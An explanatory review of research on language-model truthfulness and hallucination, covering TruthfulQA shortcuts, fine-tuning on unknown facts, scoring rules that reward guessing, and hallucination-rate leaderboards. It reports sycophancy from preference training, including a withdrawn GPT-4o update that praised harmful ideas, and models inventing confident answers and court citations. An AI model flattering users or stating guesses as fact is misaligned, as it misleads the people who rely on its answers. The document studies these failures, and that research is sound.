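### Later scores and shortcuts

Inverse scaling did not last. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) cites a 2022 result by Wei, Tay and Le that truthfulness starts to rise again beyond a certain model size. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the most capable models had the top scores by January 2025. Developers had also added the kinds of post-training the original paper recommended, so the reversal does not show that size alone solves the problem.

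High scores on TruthfulQA have also become harder to interpret. Many researchers use a multiple-choice version with one right answer and four or five wrong ones. The wrong answers are often paraphrases of one another, so a model that sees all the options can pick the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions.

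In response, Evans and colleagues released a version with only two options per question. This removes the odd one out but leaves other clues. *judging by the cover*, an online audit of the benchmark, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. If negations occurred independently in the two answers, someone who chose the answer that opens with a negation, and guessed when both or neither did, would score about 60% without reading any questions. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them.

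### The persona hypothesis

A model can become more truthful without learning new facts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it does so by inferring what kind of source wrote a text. No source is right about everything, but reliable sources may share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that groups these sources together has what the researchers call a truthful persona. If a new passage seems to come from this group, the model continues it with claims that such sources would make.

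The researchers tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, based on the model's internal activity as it read the question and before it began to answer. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

They also fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which covered unrelated facts. A second test used 83 misconceptions from another benchmark. The table gives the share of truthful answers:

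| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, AI judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24% | 15% | 45% |

Knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help a model answer a question about the climate, so the model must have learned something more general. Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made it adopt the truthful persona. A simpler explanation is that it learned to answer "no", which they admit is often correct on TruthfulQA. On the other misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score by 5 percentage points, within the margin of error of about 10, while training on false answers lowered it by more than 23. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can make a model generally untruthful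 than that it can make a model generally truthful.

The researchers used artificial arithmetic to test the role of the training data. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and simulated writers differed in how often they used the true one. They trained a small network on equations labelled with the writer's name. When some writers were truthful about every operator, the network correctly predicted that another truthful writer would use the true meaning of an operator that this writer had never used in training. When the writers were truthful about different operators, the network had no consistently truthful group to learn from, and it predicted that the most truthful writer would use the false meaning.

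In the version with a truthful group, the network's internal activity contained both the true and the false answer, whichever writer it was imitating. This suggests that the network computed both answers and then selected one. Fine-tuning might therefore make a model more truthful by changing which answer it selects.

Real text rarely labels its writers so clearly, and true answers may be harder to compute than false ones. Joshi and colleagues also caution that their experiments show only that the model can use some features to group truthful sources. If the main feature is a formal style, the model would group formally written falsehoods with the truthful sources.

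### When the demonstrator knows more or less than the model

Even if all the demonstrations are true, copying them can teach a model to make false statements. In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao traces this to information that the demonstrator has and the model lacks. If h is the missing information, the model learns to give a reply x the probability

P(x) = Σ P(x|h) P(h)

When a model imitates a writer who had information it can't see, sampling a reply from the model is the same as guessing that information and then replying as if the guess were a known fact. Suppose a doctor reads each patient's chart and tells 10% of patients that they are allergic to penicillin. A model that learns from these replies without seeing the charts will tell a random 10% of patients the same thing, and 90% of those statements will be false. The model's probabilities are calibrated, because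 10% is the correct rate. But its wording is as certain as the doctor's, so patients can't tell from the reply that the model guessed.

Copying can also teach a model to withhold what it knows, if a demonstrator writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) describes both effects. Gao considers withholding less dangerous than guessing, though it can make a model seem less knowledgeable than it is.

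John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to chatbots in a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley. One of his examples, The Decoder reported, was a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model hasn't already learned that the title is "Solo", training it on this correct answer teaches it to answer even when it lacks the information. People who write demonstrations usually can't tell which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when a larger model writes demonstrations for a smaller one.

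Schulman proposed adding demonstrations that express uncertainty or question a false premise, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to do so. Gao notes that reinforcement learning favours calibration, because overconfident actions earn less reward. But a badly designed reward can cause other problems.

### Training on unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how unfamiliar facts affect PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model each question many times, using ten different sets of example questions and two temperatures. A fact counted as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and as highly known if it always gave the right answer at temperature 0. The two categories in between were maybe known and weakly known.

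They fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets from each category. They then tested each copy on new questions, both at the point where it performed best on separate validation questions and after 50 passes through the data:

| Training facts | All questions: best point | All questions: 50 passes | Highly known facts: best point | Highly known facts: 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
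| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it had once reliably answered correctly. It learned these facts slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. Facts that the model knew less securely were more useful for training than facts it knew perfectly, because they taught it to use less secure knowledge better.

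In mixed datasets, accuracy fell steadily as the model learned more of the unknown examples. According to a linear model fitted to the results, learning a full dataset of known facts would raise accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, and learning a full dataset of unknown facts would lower it by 8.3. Accuracy also fell on types of questions that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering questions without knowing the answers.

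Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in the fine-tuning data reduced the errors. When half the fine-tuning questions were unknown, this change raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of them. Right answers therefore fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 also tried to keep fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

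### How models answer unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that fine-tuning teaches a model a "blind guess" to give when it doesn't know the answer. This guess is the response with the lowest average loss over all the unfamiliar training examples.

In one test, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the model usually chose the right letter if the topic was familiar. The less familiar the topic, the closer its choices came to an even split between B and C.

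The researchers then used trivia questions to teach the model to abstain. When they labeled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", the model abstained more often as new questions became less familiar. It abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions when they gave the same number of these labels to randomly chosen examples. Training a model on "I don't know" answers therefore helps only if those answers are paired with questions about things the model doesn't know.

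The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning. The model gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. When it also lost 3 points for abstaining, it guessed on unfamiliar questions, because a wrong guess scored no worse than abstaining. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. In that case, an answer that is right with probability p scores 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining only if p is above 60%.

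### Why known facts disappear

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the errors Gekhman and colleagues had observed are mainly a form of forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on known and unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known before fine-tuning. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high.

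Kaplan and colleagues tested whether all unknown facts do similar damage, as they should if the model is simply learning to answer without knowing. They taught it which countries contained various invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million new facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points for the realistic names but by no more than 4 for the codes.

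Mixtures of the two gave intermediate results. The table shows how similar the model's internal representations of the new names were to those of real cities before fine-tuning, and how much accuracy fell after it learned 10,000 facts:

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
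| Fully realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The researchers explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has a vector k and each answer a vector u. Learning that a new subject goes with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η × u_y · (u_a − ū) × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, whereas a random code has little effect on Milan.

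This is good evidence against Gekhman and colleagues' earlier explanation, but it does not refute Gao and Schulman. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Gao and Schulman were mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer, which is the case Kang and colleagues tested. A model could both forget facts through interference and learn to guess.

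The researchers also used this finding to develop a remedy. They briefly fine-tuned the model on known facts and saved a copy, then continued training on all the facts while penalizing KL divergence from the copy's predictions. This reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new ones. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the loss of known facts fell from 7.4 points to 1.7, and the quality of the answers didn't decline. If a developer doesn't want to teach the model new facts, updating only the attention layers also works.

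### Imitating a stronger model

Small developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers instead of writing their own. In 2023, some claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT this way. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023) tested the claim by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. Most of this data came from conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online.

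Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But its factual knowledge had not improved. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, where ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

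The imitators had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, while the imitator with the most training data did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for that imitator. In one example, the imitator explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4 showed the same trends when used as a judge.

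The fall from 17 to 10 may overstate the loss of knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such declines to a conflict between the conversational training data and the test format. The last row shows that imitation can work well for a narrow task.

Training models to imitate worked reasoning has since produced much larger gains. Olmo 3 Think, which learned from more than two million worked solutions by stronger models, became far better at grade-school mathematics than its base model. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model brought little improvement, so much of the gain probably came from imitation.

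This fits Gudibande and colleagues' expectation that broad improvement would take a far larger and better dataset. Each step in a worked solution also shows how to get to the next, which a model can reuse, while a fact such as a birthday has no such steps. The gain in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that imitation can copy more than style, but it doesn't show that a small model can acquire a large one's factual knowledge in the same way.

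### Confidence and agreement in preference training

Preference training has a related weakness, because judges can reward only the accuracy they notice. Schulman said in the 2023 talk that human feedback rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Judges may lack the information to check a claim, and choosing between two answers doesn't show how much more accurate the better one is.

Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question and can either invent one or admit its ignorance. If judges reject the 30% of invented answers they notice but otherwise prefer a specific answer, the invented answer wins 70% of comparisons. With the standard reward model and β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of inventing an answer by (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800. Under these assumptions, training favors admitting ignorance only if judges notice more than half of the invented answers.

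A reward model can also misjudge answers about unfamiliar facts. Kang and colleagues trained one on examples in which every unfamiliar answer was correct, and it then tended to predict that other unfamiliar answers were correct too. Reinforcement learning with such a model would reward confident claims about obscure subjects. In their experiments, overestimated rewards did more harm than underestimated ones, and reward models designed to avoid overestimates led to more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

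Judges may also prefer answers that agree with them. A model that learns this preference becomes sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear even when that is false or harmful. Preference training can therefore reintroduce misconceptions, because judges who hold a misconception may mark down answers that correct it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it praised all their ideas, even harmful ones. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate approval or disapproval in training, according to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026).

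The same article describes a study in which Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague retested 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, and the newest models almost never invented references. Sycophancy was one of three quirks that had grown stronger. Better knowledge can keep a model from inventing references, but not from agreeing with a mistaken user if training has rewarded agreement.

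## How truthfulness is measured and how current models score

Most tests of language models give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Developers use test scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so the scoring rule can also affect how models behave outside the tests.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model whose answer has probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises its expected score.

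If a wrong answer instead costs L points, answering is worth

p − L × (1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining to answer scores 0. A model with probability p of being right then gains on average by answering only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The penalty must therefore be t/(1 − t) for a model to do best by answering only when its confidence exceeds t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 50% sure then loses 1 point on average by answering, while one that is 90% sure gains 0.6. OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives the same formula but prints the penalty for 75% as 2, which would set the threshold at 67%. The later version in *Nature* has the correct figure.

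Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers. Tests of language models rarely do. OpenAI examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but an honest abstention may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

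Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul* gives the shares of errors and abstentions, from which the scores per 100 questions follow:

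| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

A penalty of 0.05 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With the larger penalties, both models do worse than a program that always prints "I don't know", which scores 0.

### Open rubrics

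A penalty for errors works poorly if the model isn't told about it. A model with 60% confidence in an answer should give it if an error loses 1 point and abstain if an error loses 3, but ordinary questions don't include the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" evaluation, which states the rule in the prompt. The rule can be a penalty for errors or an equivalent reward for abstaining. To set a 75% confidence threshold for answering, a right answer would get full credit, an abstention 75% and a wrong answer nothing.

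With an open rubric, where the model is given the scoring rule, one model can score best under every rule because it can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Without an open rubric, a model can't adjust to the rule, so one that guesses more often scores best under some rules and one that abstains more often scores best under others.

The researchers tested this on SimpleQA with four models. They scored each model at one point per error, first without telling it the rule and then with the rule in the prompt. They also added the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. The scores per 100 questions were:

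| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and adding the check helped further. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, the researchers instead had the model pick the better of the two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two points. A developer who adopts the check would therefore gain under either rule, whereas ordinary accuracy scores fall for all four models.

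The models adjusted only partly. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to refuse every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests are closer to real use, because people rarely attach a scoring rule to a question. A test that states its scoring rule can show that a model holds back when told to, but a patient who asks about a dose gives no such instruction. Their scoring also has only three categories (right, wrong and abstained), so it has no place for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1837" and doesn't distinguish a slip in a date from a dangerous error. A test could instead use a hidden penalty suited to each question, but someone would have to decide how harmful each error is.

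Some evaluators have begun to penalise false statements. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a widely cited overall score, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5 of the index gives 5% of its weight to avoiding hallucinations in a knowledge test. The company's version of a legal test by Harvey, which is not part of the index, gives no credit for a task if the finished document contains a material hallucination. Most of the index still counts only successes. In one component, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer.

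### Tests of recall

SimpleQA consists of questions with one short factual answer, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. This makes grading easy, but the scores are weak evidence of how often models make errors in long answers. SimpleQA Verified, which Google released in 2025, is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. Google's later FACTS Leaderboard combines several kinds of factual test. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary of the leaderboard published by Hacks/Hackers, reports that the best models got about a third of facts wrong and that search tools helped.

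*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures both a model's factual knowledge and how well it recognises gaps in that knowledge. Its 6,000 specialist questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, whereas TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100, and abstentions score zero. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

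In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the questions with version 1.1, a harder set of 3,000 that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Some are public and the rest are private. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, the models should have scored higher on those. But across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

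### What a hallucination rate leaves out

AA-Omniscience also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25, its hallucination rate is 25/50, or 50%, although it answered only 25% of all the questions wrongly.

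Four invented models show how little the rate may have to do with the number of false answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, share of answers given | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 25 | 25 | 33% | 50% |
| Model B | 90 | 5 | 5 | 5% | 50% |
| Model C | 70 | 25 | 5 | 26% | 83% |
| Model D | 5 | 5 | 90 | 50% | 5% |

Model B makes a fifth as many errors as model A but has the same rate. Model C is model A after learning the answers to 20 questions on which it used to abstain. This makes it more useful and no less truthful, but raises its rate from 50% to 83%. Model D has the lowest rate because it can answer very few questions correctly and usually abstains on the rest.

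The rate measures only how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* correctly explains that the model could have a rate of 91% and still have the highest accuracy of any model tested at the time, because the rate leaves out the questions the model got right.

Under this definition, a model's score on the Intelligence Index can fall when it answers more questions correctly. The index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. If it correctly answered one more question instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise by one point, adding 0.10 to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, subtracting 0.14, so the index would fall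 by 0.04. Scoring wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this.

### Results in late 2026

The table combines the version 1.1 leaderboard from early December with the October figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Where the company doesn't give a number, it is calculated from the others using the definitions, so some figures are approximate.

| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
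|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate of the four but also the most right answers, and it gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon is rarely wrong but leaves half the questions without a full answer. Fable may be the better choice for someone who can check answers quickly, and Argon for someone who can't check them.

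A capable model can have a high rate partly because it has answered the easier questions correctly, so the rate covers only the hardest ones. It may also recognise more of the names in those questions without having learned the particular fact, which can lead it to guess. Training that rewards right answers and gives nothing for abstaining also encourages guessing. A small model can have a low rate for the opposite reason. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters according to its name, had the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

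The best scores have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, leading models scored slightly above 0, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. In an April 2026 snapshot by Artificial Analysis, the highest accuracy was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. The December figures are 79% and 4%, from different models. The newer questions are harder for most models, so they can't explain the improvement in accuracy.

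The change in the test's questions may explain some of the fall in hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate for Argon of 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones at the same reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Rates from different versions of the test are therefore not directly comparable.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The figure is probably for Carbon with medium reasoning, which Artificial Analysis lists at 4%, compared with 11% for high reasoning. The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. If Carbon got 55% of the questions right at the medium setting (an invented figure), it would have given wrong answers to 4.2% of the remaining 45%,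 or about 2% of all questions. Voss makes the same mistake with a Grok model that "hallucinated on roughly 22%" of questions. The April leaderboard lists 22% as that model's hallucination rate, so it got a smaller share of all questions wrong.

### Conversations and documents

Single-question tests miss the errors that arise when a model builds on its earlier mistakes in a conversation. *HalluHard* (2026) therefore starts from 950 questions about law, research, medicine and coding, and continues each one over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and in 60% without it.

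The 30% hallucination rate with search is not an estimate for everyday use, because the researchers chose difficult questions. The test asks models to cite sources and checks whether those sources support their claims. The rate therefore includes errors that mislead the user, such as misstating a real court judgment, as well as true statements that cite a page that doesn't support them. Opus 4.5 is also an older model, and a comparison between models with search partly measures the quality of their search tools.

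Tests of faithfulness give the model a document and check whether its summary adds anything. Because they measure agreement with the document, they pass a summary that repeats the document's false claims and fail one that adds a true statement. Voss quotes July 2026 results from the best-known of these tests, by the company Vectara, in which the rate of unfaithful summaries was 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the oldest of the three and was built to be fast and cheap, so a model that contains more knowledge can apparently still be less faithful.

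*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on small artificial worlds that the researchers specified in full, which avoids disputes about what is true. On the twelve hardest combinations of level and text format, GPT-5.5 with reasoning had an average error rate of 17.1%, and OpenAI's older o3 had one of 15.5%. The researchers picked these combinations because several models did badly on them, so the averages overstate how often models misread descriptions of such worlds in general.

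Longer answers are harder to grade, and many tests use a checklist of points that a good answer should contain. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) shows that such checklists can miss dangerous errors. In one example, researchers took a safe medical answer and raised the dose a hundredfold. An AI grader using the same checklist gave the two answers indistinguishable scores, because the checklist covered what an answer should include but not whether everything in it was true. Adding the known errors to the checklist improved detection, but someone has to foresee those errors. Checking answers against retrieved evidence also helped, but it flagged some of the original answers too.

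### Full Fact's benchmark

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on topics that matter to the public, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. They judged whether the answers were accurate, up to date, consistent from day to day, open about sources and uncertainty, and fair on civic questions.

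Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. The recurring errors were subtler. Some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The sources they named varied, and a few answers changed materially over time.

AA-Omniscience asks each question only once, so it can't detect this kind of inconsistency. A chatbot that answers correctly on six days out of seven might pass or fail depending on the day. Full Fact's 22 questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but repeating them and scoring the answers by hand reveals problems that larger automatic tests miss. For example, an automatic test may accept an answer that is correct for England but wrong for Scotland because it matches the answer key.

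### Which weaknesses have faded

Many familiar complaints about language models are out of date. The Stanford study by Owen Queen and a colleague, which found that the newest models almost never invent references, also measured how long such weaknesses last. According to Губайловский, the researchers reused the original prompts from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. Nearly half of the weaknesses had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after they were first described.

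Some weaknesses lasted much longer than others. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the first report, but a stereotyped description of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. About 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication.

Using the original prompts makes the comparison fair, but it may exaggerate the progress. Examples such as counting the letter r in "strawberry" circulate widely online, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. They could still make errors on a new prompt that tests the same ability.

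Published error rates also lag behind the models people use. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days (almost 16 months) old when the results appeared online. Weaknesses in the Stanford study took about that long to disappear on average, so newer models may no longer have a problem by the time a typical paper describes it.

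### Fabricated citations in court

Court records seem to contradict the finding about invented references. Voss reports that a public tracker of US court cases in which AI had invented citations listed about 200 in mid-2025 and 1,598 by June 2026. In one case, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

The two findings are compatible because the tracker counts cases and the study measures how models respond to given prompts. The number of cases depends on how many filings lawyers and other litigants write with AI, how often the models invent a citation, how often nobody checks it, and how often a court notices. If models invented citations a fifth as often but AI-assisted filings became twenty times as common, the number of cases would still quadruple, all else being equal. The total is also cumulative, and courts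 may have become better at spotting fabrications.

Differences in models and tasks may explain part of the gap. A filing may have been written with an older or cheaper model, and the court notices the error only later. Academic references also differ from legal precedents, so a model that improves on one may not improve as much on the other. The court figures are good evidence that fabricated citations still cause harm, but they don't show whether current models invent them more or less often than earlier ones did.

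Using another model to check references can create new errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could tell real bibliography entries from fabricated ones. Mistral Large wrongly flagged 25% of real papers from 2021–2023 and 79% of those from 2024–2025. It probably treated papers it hadn't seen in training as fake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, whose training data are more recent, did not show this increase.

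### Search

Search lowers error rates because a model can read a fact instead of recalling it. In *HalluHard*, search roughly halved the error rate for Claude Opus 4.5. It should help most with facts that have changed recently. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on rules and findings that had since been replaced. Without search, all twelve did almost perfectly when the change was old and well established. On recent changes, accuracy fell to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 76% for GPT-4o.

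The same experiment shows that search can make answers less accurate. A single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones, and answers about software were harder to overturn than answers about medicine. A real search usually returns several pages, and a current one might reduce the damage. But the most popular page on a medical question may well be older than the latest guideline.

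Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI points out that when a search finds nothing and the test gives no credit for abstaining, guessing still has a higher expected score.

### Longer reasoning

More reasoning before an answer has mixed effects. In the hardest part of *HalluWorld*, it lowered the average error rate from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were given all the information, so reasoning could help them work out what followed from it.

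On AA-Omniscience, which requires models to answer from memory, Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% with high reasoning and 4% with medium reasoning. Longer reasoning may lead the model to attempt more questions, and some of the extra answers will be right, so the two rates alone don't show which setting is better for users.

Reports on commercial products often combine several methods. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) cites a study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which search and extended reasoning together lowered the hallucination rate to 8.6%, and an instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%. Blake also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cut factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% on the company's own tests at low reasoning effort. Blake doesn't say how hard the questions were or how often the models abstained,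 so these figures can't be compared with one another or with AA-Omniscience results.

### Abstention and its cost

Abstaining prevents errors but also withholds some right answers. The size of this trade-off is clearest in Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, because they tested the same models on the same questions with and without it. In the original test, with no scoring rule in the prompt, the changes per 100 questions were:

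| Model | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost | Right answers before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 10 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 7 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | 32 | 13 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 3 | 37 |

Grok 4 lost about a quarter of its right answers and Claude Opus 4.5 about a twelfth. For Gemini 3 Pro, the least favourable case, the check is worthwhile if the harm from an error is more than about half the benefit of a right answer. The check takes three requests instead of one, two for the answers and one to compare them. It can't catch a mistake the model repeats in both answers, such as a widely shared misconception.

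Training a model to abstain avoids the extra requests, but it can still lower accuracy. On the older version of AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon got 50% of the questions right, 5 points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 13 fewer than GPT-6 Astra. Argon made far fewer errors than Astra, so their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. Astra would have been well ahead if errors carried no penalty, and Argon would have been well ahead if each error lost 3 points. The 13-point gap doesn't show how much abstaining lowers accuracy, because Argon may simply know less than Astra.

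### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A model can also answer and say how sure it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't encourage this, because a right answer earns 1 point whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues proposed a different reward in 2025. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states, the reward is

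c − (q − c)²

If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when q equals p. A model that is right half the time earns 0.25 on average if it states 50% confidence and 0 if it states 100%.

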